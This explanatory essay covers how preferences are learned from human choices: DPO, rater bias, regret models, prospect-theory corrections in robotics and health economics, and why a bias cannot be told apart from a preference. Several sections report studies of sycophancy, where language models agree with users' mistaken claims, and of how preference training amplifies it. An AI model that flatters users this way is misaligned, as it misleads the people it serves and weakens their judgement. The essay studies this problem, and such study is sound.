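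r(x, y) = β_DPO × ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β_DPO × ln Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But Z(x) is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β_DPO × [ln(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − ln(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))])

Only the two models' probabilities remain, and developers can compute those, so they can train the chatbot itself to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. As Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) explain in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, the chatbot's log-probability relative to the reference model in effect takes the place of the reward.

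DPO removes the reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so a bias in the comparisons can still reach the chatbot. β_DPO affects how strongly it does. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two answers, and people prefer one of them 70% of the time. With β_DPO = 1, the ideal chatbot gives that answer 7 times for every 3 times it gives the other, which matches people's choices. With β_DPO = 0.1, the ratio is 7/3 to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1, so the chatbot almost always gives the answer that 70% of people prefer.

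### Why developers use comparisons

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't yet write the better one themselves, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models with human feedback. Comparisons are especially useful for qualities like tone, where there is no single correct answer to copy. The developer also doesn't have to explain how people judge. A rater may care about politeness in a way that no psychologist has described, and the reward model can still learn that preference if it affects enough choices.

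Raters can also record how much better an answer is. Lambert cites an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude. But developers usually reduce these judgements to "chosen" and "rejected", so the model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people agree. That estimate can be misleading. If 99 people in 100 choose $101 over $100, the fitted difference is 4.6, more than five times the difference between replies A and B, although nobody cares much about the extra dollar.

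Lambert doubts that one number can represent preferences at all, since they change over time and depend on how the question is framed. I think this is a fair criticism of treating the score as a measure of what people want. It matters less if developers only need to avoid clearly bad answers.

### Random error averages out, but shared bias doesn't

As with the question about Linda, asking more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose raters pick one of two equally good replies 60% of the time because it agrees with the user. The observed share will usually lie between 50% and 70% after 100 comparisons, and between 59% and 61% after 10,000.

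Zhu and colleagues prove that when people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, four times as many comparisons halve the bound on the random error. But the bound is loose for options that people rarely compared. One of these can get the highest score by luck, and a system that always picks the top-scoring option will then choose it. For any number of comparisons, they can construct a case where such a system loses at least 0.1 in expected reward. They propose lowering the scores of options with little data, which protects against bad luck but not against a bias that most raters share.

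### Agreement with the user

The best-studied shared bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Researchers call the resulting behaviour *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, and used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model's. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers.

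Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. The researchers had chosen each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, which made the test demanding.

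People may like such answers even when the answers harm them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. A regression in the paper's 2025 preprint shows that participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses 0.38 points higher in quality and were more likely to want to use the model again. A comparison made straight after the conversation would record that approval but not whether the user later repaired the conflict.

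More recent work suggests that the bias in existing datasets is fairly small. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with a claim the user made. Their data came from HH-RLHF, the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less |
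|---|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF** | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| **Community Alignment** | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This choice was often right because the user's claim was valid. But when users made mistaken moral claims, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that if most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

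### How training can amplify a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias can grow. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and raters prefer any agreeing answer to any correction 59% of the time. The ideal chatbot from the derivation above then agrees 38% of the time with β_DPO = 1 and 94% of the time with β_DPO = 0.1. If the reference model almost never agrees with the mistake, there is little agreement to amplify.

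In this theory, the average log-odds across pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer determine which kind of answer gets the higher average reward. The agreeing answer can win most pairs and still get a lower average reward. For example, if it has a 60% chance of winning in each of nine pairs and a 1% chance in the tenth, its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative. A few corrections that people strongly prefer can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement in the other pairs.

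Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a mistake over correcting it. For each of a set of prompts containing a mistake, they generated and scored 64 answers of each kind. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30–40% of the prompts. On these prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and choosing from more answers increased it further. On the other prompts, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer.

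This may be why studies of whole training runs give mixed results. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and some forms increased during it. Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence that comparisons aren't the main source of sycophancy in these models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. But the examples used in the stage before preference training may reflect raters' preferences indirectly, if chatbots trained on comparisons wrote some of them.

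Length raises a similar problem. Lambert lists it with honesty, tone and taste among the qualities that a reward model compresses into one score. People may have good reason to choose longer answers, which often contain more useful detail. But a reward model that learns to favour length itself will also reward padding. If the longer answer is always the more informative one, the analyst can't tell whether people chose it for its length or its information. The analyst needs pairs with the same content at different lengths.

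### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The usual choice model can also misread people who have no bias at all. Engineers who train robots often show people two short clips of behaviour, and assume that people prefer the clip with more total reward, R:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best available:

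P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

regret(A) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The sum covers every step in the clip. V\*(s) is the expected total reward from state s if the robot acts as well as possible, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first and then acts as well as possible. A clip in which the robot always takes the best action has a regret of zero. This regret is different from action regret, which is used to score learners.

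Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point with each step. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. But each step away loses 1 point and adds a step back, which loses another, so clip B has a regret of 4 and clip A has none. The regret model predicts that people choose A 98% of the time, which seems much more realistic. It also scores the purchase of a lottery ticket by whether the ticket was worth buying, while the usual model favours a clip in which the ticket happens to win.

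The models also differ in identifiability. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If people follow the total-reward model instead, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough. For example, adding 2 points to the reward for every step turns the robot's penalty of 1 into a bonus of 1. If the clips being compared are equally long, both gain the same amount and no comparison changes, but a robot trained on the new rewards will avoid the goal forever to keep collecting points. The arbitrary zero of the reward scale is harmless when ranking replies to one question, but not when the robot can choose how long a task lasts.

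Comparisons can also fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. If people always prefer the clip with more reward, they rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the risk is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Random error would help, because how often people choose the worse clip depends on how much worse it is.

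Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched clips of a delivery van on a grid. They had first taught the participants the rewards in dollars, such as a gain of $50 for reaching the destination and a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted held-out preferences better, with a log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are equivalent to giving the recorded choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so even the regret model left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

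The researchers also used each model to learn rewards from these preferences, then calculated how well a van would drive using those rewards. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences. With many preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model's was usually slightly better.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is doubtful when the task is unfamiliar. The analyst also has to work out the best behaviour for every candidate reward function, and Knox and colleagues had to approximate this even for a small grid. For short clips of a familiar task, it is worth fitting both models and keeping the one that better predicts held-out comparisons.

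## The same choices read by both methods

Suppose a robot's owner is indifferent between a sure delay with a penalty of 1 and a 1% risk of a collision with a penalty of C. A learner that assumes expected utility solves 0.01 × C = 1 and gets C = 100. A learner that assumes cumulative prospect theory (CPT) and uses the 1992 probability-weighting formula for losses, with δ = 0.69, gives the 1% risk a weight of 0.040, so C is about 25.

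Neither learner fits the owner's choices better as long as the risk stays at 1%, because 0.01 × 100 and 0.040 × 25 both equal 1. They disagree once the risk changes:

| Risk of a collision | Delay the owner would accept to avoid it (C = 100, accurate probabilities) | Delay the owner would accept to avoid it (C = 25, distorted probabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **1%** | 1 | 1 |
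| **10%** | 10 | 4.3 |
| **50%** | 50 | 11 |
| **100%** | 100 | 25 |

If the owner does distort probabilities in this way, the expected-utility learner predicts that they would accept a delay of 50 to avoid a 50% risk, when they would accept only about 11. It also underestimates their caution about a one-in-a-thousand risk. If the owner instead weighs probabilities accurately and simply hates collisions, the CPT learner makes the opposite errors.

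The difference between the two answers matters even at a 1% risk if a robot decides on the owner's behalf. An adviser who considers the distortion a mistake would combine the cost of 25 with the actual probability. The 1% risk then has an expected cost of 0.25, so the robot should go ahead, and it should accept any risk up to 4% to avoid the delay. If a collision really costs 100, that is up to four times the risk the owner would tolerate. Combining the cost of 100 with the distorted weight is also a mistake, because it counts the owner's caution twice.

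The figure of 25 depends on the details of the bias model, which here makes value proportional to cost. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88 instead, C rises to about 39. If the analyst keeps value proportional to cost but puts 0.69 into Prelec's curve, C falls to about 18. Loss aversion doesn't affect C, because the delay and the collision are both losses and λ cancels.

If the last column of the table describes the owner, their pairwise choices would imply a collision cost of about 210 at a risk of 0.1%, 100 at 1%, 43 at 10% and 23 at 50%. No single cost fits all of these choices, so the expected-utility learner's estimate would be a compromise that depends on which risks the analyst asked about. If most of the questions involved low risks, the robot would be too cautious when the risk was high.

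### Simulated users among pedestrians

In July 2026, Tung and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in a simulation. A robot moved through corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces, and chose between seven manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning left. The true reward function was a weighted sum of five features:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| **Progress towards the goal** | 0.30 |
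| **Distance kept from pedestrians** | 0.10 |
| **Smoothness of the path** | 0.05 |
| **Making pedestrians change course** | −0.20 |
| **Collisions** | −0.25 |

Three simulated users, or "teachers", compared pairs of manoeuvres using these weights. One followed expected utility, another used CPT with the 1992 parameter values, and the third used a stronger version of CPT with exponents of 0.80, λ = 3, and γ and δ both at 0.50. The expected-utility learner estimated only the five weights, while the CPT learner estimated the weights and the CPT parameters together. Tung and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and measured action regret in scenes held out of training.

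Each learner had lower regret than the other when its model matched the teacher's. With the CPT teachers, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. The CPT learner's disadvantage with the expected-utility teacher should shrink with enough data, since expected utility is a special case of CPT. More data can't correct the expected-utility learner's mismatch with the CPT teachers, because no setting of its five weights turns it into a CPT model.

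The experiment's conditions favoured the bias model. The CPT learner used the same kind of model that had generated the choices, so the results don't show how well it would handle a different form of bias. The CPT teachers also gave unusually heavy weight to rare losses, because Tung and colleagues put the 1992 values into Prelec's formula. The stronger version gives a 1% risk of a loss a weight of 0.117, about three times the 1992 estimate. A milder bias would give the CPT learner less of an advantage.

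A robot that should act as its user would act should aim for low action regret, but a learner can achieve that by reproducing the teacher's caution. An adviser who wants to remove the distortion needs to know whether the learner recovered the five weights. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner distorts the weights to explain risk-sensitive choices, as in the collision example, but low regret doesn't show that the CPT learner recovered them correctly. The study involved no human subjects.

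### Drivers at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues surveyed 30 people online, asking them to imagine returning a rental car as the traffic light ahead turned yellow. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The researchers varied the chance of a red light, how they described that chance, and whether people had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide.

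Most people stopped in every condition. This was the better choice on average when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, but not when it had a 5% chance. In other questions, where one option was much better on average, people picked it 93% of the time, so they weren't simply choosing carelessly.

Distorted probabilities are a plausible explanation. A 5% chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average, but someone whose choices fit the 1992 parameters would pay up to about $41 to avoid it. Ordinary risk aversion has a much smaller effect, since a person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility would pay only about $25.12. However, the fines were imaginary, and some drivers may have stopped because they dislike breaking the law.

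Kwon and colleagues fitted a noisily rational model and a CPT model to the choices. They scored each model by the log of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted shares of people choosing each option, so lower is better. Across the driving conditions, the CPT model scored −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. The difference came from the 5% condition. The models did about equally well in the 95% condition, where most people made the better choice.

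### Towers worth 20 and 21 points

The cup-stacking task was an online survey of 50 people followed by a laboratory experiment with 10. In the survey, people watched five videos of each tower. The stable tower stood every time, but the unstable tower stood only once. People then chose which tower they would build with the robot.

The CPT model scored −8.7 on people's choices, compared with −1.3 for the noisily rational model. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to the same choices they used for the scores. Those choices can be summarized by one number, the share of people who picked the stable tower. A model with five extra parameters should be able to match that number almost exactly. The noisily rational model can't, because its prediction for the stable tower never exceeds 50%. If the scores use natural logarithms, a prediction of 50%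 would score −1.3 when about 85% of people choose the stable tower.

The significance test for the survey adds little. Although 50 people took part, the test has 29 degrees of freedom, which is what you would get from the 30 sets of parameters that the researchers sampled for each model. It therefore seems to measure variation in the fitting procedure, not between people.

In the laboratory, each person built ten practice towers and then one tower with each version of the robot. The robot with the noisily rational model reached for the cup needed for the unstable tower, and often got in the way. People finished faster with the CPT model (t = 2.89 with 9 degrees of freedom, p < 0.05), and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues report the difference in distance as significant, but t = 2.24 is just short of significance at the usual 5% level on a two-sided test.

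Better predictions evidently helped the robot, but the experiment doesn't show that people distorted the probabilities. The unstable tower had an expected value of 21 points and the stable one 20, so a very slight dislike of risk would reverse the ranking. If the utility of x points is x^a, the stable tower is better for any a below about 0.97. With an exponent of 0.88 and accurate probabilities, the stable tower has a utility of 14.0 and the unstable one 12.0. A β of about 0.56 then predicts the 75% rate of choosing the stable tower that Kwon and colleagues observed in the laboratory.

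People's experience in practice could also explain their choices. Someone who tried the unstable tower five times had a 33% chance of never seeing it stand, and might reasonably have believed it almost never stood. A robot that expected most people to build the stable tower would also have reached for the right cup. A bias model has the advantage of predicting what people will do when the odds or the points change, but the tower task kept both the same.

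A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is better evidence for CPT. Seventeen people played two maze games, each with a 5% chance that they were in a second maze with different rewards. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's moves in one game and tested them on the other. The CPT model predicted the second game significantly better. In that game, 12 of the 17 people gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. But 15 gave up some reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10 points.

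A general dislike of risk can explain the second choice but not the first. The 1992 parameters predict both, in line with the fourfold pattern that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe. The players had only two minutes for each game, though, so some may have relied on rough calculations.

### Real purchases

*Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tested a prospect-theory model on much larger records of what people bought or rated. Buyers don't know whether they will like a product, so the model uses the distribution of its past star ratings as the probabilities of different levels of satisfaction. Ratings above the person's reference point count as gains and ratings below it as losses. The model learns a reference point for each person and the other prospect-theory parameters for each pairing of a person and a product.

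One rival method, Bayesian personalised ranking, is a form of comparison learning. It treats each purchase as evidence that the person preferred that product to others they didn't buy, and has no model of risk. Ge and colleagues hid each person's latest choice among 100 random products and asked each method to rank all 101. The table shows a standard score for how close to the top the method put the right product, counting only the first ten places, with 100 as the maximum:

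| Dataset | Comparison learning | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Amazon electronics** | 17.9 | 21.1 |
| **Amazon films and TV** | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| **Amazon books** | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| **MovieLens** | 41.0 | 47.9 |
| **Ciao** | 29.8 | 32.0 |
| **Epinions** | 53.4 | 56.0 |

The prospect-theory model also beat the three other baselines on every dataset. This is encouraging for prediction, since the test used later choices that the model hadn't seen. But none of the four baselines was an expected-utility version of the same model, so the improvement could come from using star ratings, or from how the model adapts to each person, rather than from distorted probabilities.

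Ge and colleagues restricted γ and δ to values between 0 and 1, which builds in the usual direction of the bias, so the model also couldn't have shown that shoppers underweight rare outcomes. They had no prices for three of the datasets and gave every product in them the same price, so the sizes of the gains and losses are only rough. These limits are acceptable for recommending products, but measuring how much a shopper minds a bad purchase requires better evidence.

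### Correcting health utilities

Since well before these robot experiments, health economists have tried to correct for distorted probabilities when measuring preferences. To compare treatments, they assign living with a condition a utility between 0 (death) and 1 (full health). In the *standard gamble*, people choose between living with the condition for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. If someone is indifferent between the two when the treatment has a 90% chance of success, the condition's utility is 0.90 under expected utility theory.

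Someone who overweights the 10% risk of death will ask for a higher chance of success before accepting the treatment, which makes their condition look milder than it is. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes correcting the answers for this overweighting. With γ = 0.61, a 90% chance has a weight of 0.71, so the corrected utility of the condition is about 0.71 instead of 0.90 if loss aversion is ignored.

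To include loss aversion, the analyst has to choose a reference point. If people compare both outcomes with living with the condition, which has utility u, then full health is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. Someone who is indifferent at a success probability of p satisfies

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. Solving for u gives

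u = w⁺(p)/(w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

With the 1992 parameters, the same answer of 90% can therefore mean several things:

| Correction | Reference point | Utility of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Not needed | 0.90 |
| **Probability weighting only** | Death | 0.71 |
| **Loss aversion only** | The condition | 0.80 |
| **Both** | The condition | 0.65 |

Researchers can't observe the true utility to see which row is right, so they check whether different ways of asking give the same answer after correction. In the certainty equivalence method, for example, people see a fixed gamble and name the certain outcome they consider equally good. Under expected utility, this should give the same utilities as the standard gamble, but the standard gamble usually gives higher ones. In the 2001 experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues' correction removed the discrepancy, even though they took its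 parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's study of choices about money.

Prospect theory did less well in a harder test. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) reports a study in which 65 economics students valued two health states using five methods and three lengths of life, which gives 60 comparisons between methods. The methods differed significantly in 44 of the 60 under expected utility, and in 33 under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters. When the researchers fitted new parameters, the number fell to 15, but they chose those parameters to make the methods agree as closely as possible. The students also seemed to overweight small probabilities less than the 1992 values imply, so the standard correction was too strong for some of their answers.

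Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, looked for contradictions within one method. His 30 participants valued 10, 20 and 30 years of healthy life in gambles between 40 years and immediate death. He then changed the outcomes of the gambles. If someone gives 20 years a utility of 0.8 and 10 years a utility of 0.6, for instance, they should be indifferent between a certain 20 years and an even chance of 40 years or 10. Oliver made seven comparisons of this kind and counted how many showed a significant inconsistency:

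| Correction | Inconsistent comparisons, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| **None** | 3 |
| **Probability weighting only (no reference point)** | 5 |
| **Loss aversion and probability weighting** | 3 |
| **Loss aversion only** | 1 |

Correcting only for distorted probabilities made people's answers less consistent. With only 30 participants, the study may have missed some real inconsistencies, but the result is a reason not to apply the 1992 curve automatically. Oliver suggests that a curve estimated from choices about money may not suit choices about length of life, or that probability weighting may not bias the standard gamble at all.

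Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, therefore measured the biases separately for each of 97 students. They compared the standard gamble with the *time trade-off*, which involves no risk. If someone considers 10 years with a condition as good as 6 years in full health, this method gives the condition a utility of 0.6. The table shows how much higher the average utility was in the standard gamble:

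| Health state | No correction | Corrected with standard formulas | Corrected without assuming a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mildest** | 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| **Middle** | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.014 |
| **Worst** | 0.128 | 0.092 | 0.039 |

The last correction estimated each person's decision weights at five probabilities and joined the points with straight lines. The differences were then no longer significant. The standard formulas had left large differences even though the researchers fitted them to each person, which suggests that the shape of the 1992 curve was part of the problem. The fitted curves were also much closer to accurate weighting than those from 1992. The median γ was 0.92 for gains, and the equivalent for losses was 0.84.

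Agreement between methods doesn't prove that the corrected utilities are right. In *The Corrective Approach* (2019), Lipman, Brouwer and Attema warn that a correction might push all utilities towards the middle of the scale, which would make any two methods look more alike. This probably isn't the main reason their own methods agreed more after correction, because the gap between the methods shrank by 70–86%, while the difference between the mildest and worst health states shrank by only about a fifth.

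The low corrected utilities are more worrying. The mildest state involves only slight problems with walking and everyday activities, but its corrected utility was about 0.5. Taken literally, this value would make 20 years in that state only about as good as 10 in full health. The official Dutch value for the same state is 0.876. The students' uncorrected answers were already lower, at 0.67 in the time trade-off, and the correction widened the difference.

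These corrections could change which treatments a health service pays for. Lipman and colleagues consider a treatment that costs €20,000 a year and restores full health for 30 years to people in the middle state. Each additional year of healthy life costs about €68,000 with uncorrected standard-gamble utilities but about €37,000 with corrected ones, because the correction makes the condition seem worse and so raises the estimated benefit of curing it. As of 2019, no country had adopted such corrections in its guidelines for economic evaluations.

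## Why choices alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Health economists could not check their corrected utilities against the true ones, and asking more questions would not have changed that. Even if an analyst knew what someone would do in every possible situation, any reward function could explain the behaviour if paired with a suitable bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

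### Three explanations of one driver

Suppose a driver takes a slow, safe route whenever the short one has more than a 1% risk of a collision, and otherwise takes the short one. Armstrong and Mindermann divide any explanation of such behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour. Biases belong to the planner. An explanation fits if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces what the driver does. At least three explanations fit here:

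| Driver | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational** | r, in which a collision is 100 times as bad as the delay | Choose the option with the highest expected reward |
| **Perverse** | −r, in which collisions and delays are good | Choose the option with the lowest expected reward |
| **Habitual** | Zero for every outcome | Ignore the reward and take the slow route if the risk is above 1% |

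The perverse driver behaves like the rational one because the option with the lowest −r is the option with the highest r. The habitual driver's planner has the behaviour built in and ignores its reward function. This planner also proves the general result, because it produces the same behaviour whichever reward function the analyst supplies, and the behaviour is therefore compatible with all of them.

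Asking about a 30% risk can show whether the driver hates collisions or exaggerates a 1% risk, because each explanation implies a definite choice at 30%. It can't separate the three drivers in the table, who make the same choices at every level of risk. Varying the risk is therefore useful only after the analyst has ruled out planners like the last two in the table.

Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. In the Bradley–Terry formula, β(r(A) − r(B)) stays the same if both β and r change sign. Comparison learning rules out the reversed preferences by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people usually choose what they want. The comparisons don't show that this assumption is true, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

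Acting on a wrong guess about someone's preferences can lose a lot of reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that for any course of action there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake. For example, in a single choice between two options with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible loss is 2. The best strategy for someone who knows nothing about the rewards is to toss a coin, which still risks an average loss of 1.

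### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour can be turned into such a program by adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, so together they can't be much shorter than a million bits. The habitual explanation consists of the million-bit program, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero, so it is always close to the shortest explanation possible.

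Another short explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to anything else, and assumes a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. On this account, the person has never made a mistake, and a robot that served these preferences would copy every slip. Reversing any explanation also adds very little to its length, because it takes only two minus signs. An analyst therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether to maximise a reward function or minimise it.

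Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find sensible is much longer than these, because it would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, much of the difficulty would remain, because the others would be only slightly longer.

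Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time leaves the habitual explanation about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex rules out the habitual driver, but allows one who follows a habit on weekdays and gets a reward for each action at weekends. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

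### Christiano's lookup table

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, a problem Christiano considers wide open.

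Christiano reasons that greater accuracy, which usually improves a model of behaviour, cannot help here because the table is already perfect. A machine that follows the table will only imitate the person, including their mistakes. To do better, it needs information about which entries are mistakes, and the table doesn't contain that. He therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair".

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks. When people drive from one place to another, they behave roughly rationally, and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doubts that this would work for designing a city or running a company.

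### What can break the tie

People judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational others are, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

The most natural assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the perverse and habitual drivers, whose planners would do badly with most reward functions, but not a driver who wants to make every movement they make. To exclude that driver, the analyst also has to limit the reward function, for instance by letting it depend on arrival time and safety but not on each turn of the wheel.

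Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 result showing that an analyst can identify the reward function exactly if they know one way of behaving, perhaps doing nothing, that gives zero reward on average in every situation. This assumption resolves a different ambiguity, the zero point of the reward function, but doesn't show that the choice model is right.

Known rewards provide a more direct test. An analyst can pay people a fixed amount per point in one task, see how their choices depart from the best ones, and assume that they make the same errors in another task where the rewards are unknown. That assumption is weak because people may have learned tricks for one task that they don't use in the other.

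Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds three kings and two tens. Only four tens would beat her. That hand is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Knowing whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner would distinguish them, but someone looking for this in her brain would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner. Asking her may be easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if she usually tells the truth about what she wants.

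The analyst should also check what the person knew. A doctor's decision may look like a mistake because the doctor noticed something that nobody recorded. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions look optimal. If the change is small and plausible, missing information may explain the decision better than a bias does.

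### Learning an unknown bias

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn the planner from data. They simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids with walls, seven squares with rewards or penalties, and a chance of slipping sideways at each step. One agent planned perfectly. The other five were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, a short-sighted agent, and two agents that misjudged where a step would take them, one overconfident and one underconfident. The researchers also made a noisy version of each of the six.

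A neural network played the part of the planner. The researchers had 8,000 demonstrations, each showing what an agent would do anywhere on one grid, and used them in two ways:

- **With some known rewards:** They trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. They then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards on the other 1,000 grids until the network's behaviour matched the agent's.
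- **With no known rewards:** They first trained the network to imitate simulated rational agents. Starting from there, they adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 demonstrations.

Both methods assume that an agent plans in the same way on every grid. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a noisily rational agent and didn't adapt it to the biased ones. They also tried replacing the network with an exact planner, which calculates nearly optimal behaviour directly. The score is the reward from planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

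| Method | Six noise-free agents | Six noisy agents | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network, assumes optimality** | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| **Network, assumes noisy rationality** | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| **Network, learns with some known rewards** | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| **Network, learns from a rational start** | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| **Network, learns without a rational start** | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
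| **Exact planner** | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

The paper's abstract concludes that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The evidence comes from the perfectly rational agent, for which the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the network with some known rewards recovered 86.9%. The exact planner also did best on the other five noise-free agents. But the exact planner recovered only 8.7% of the reward for two of the noisy agents and about 48% for another two.

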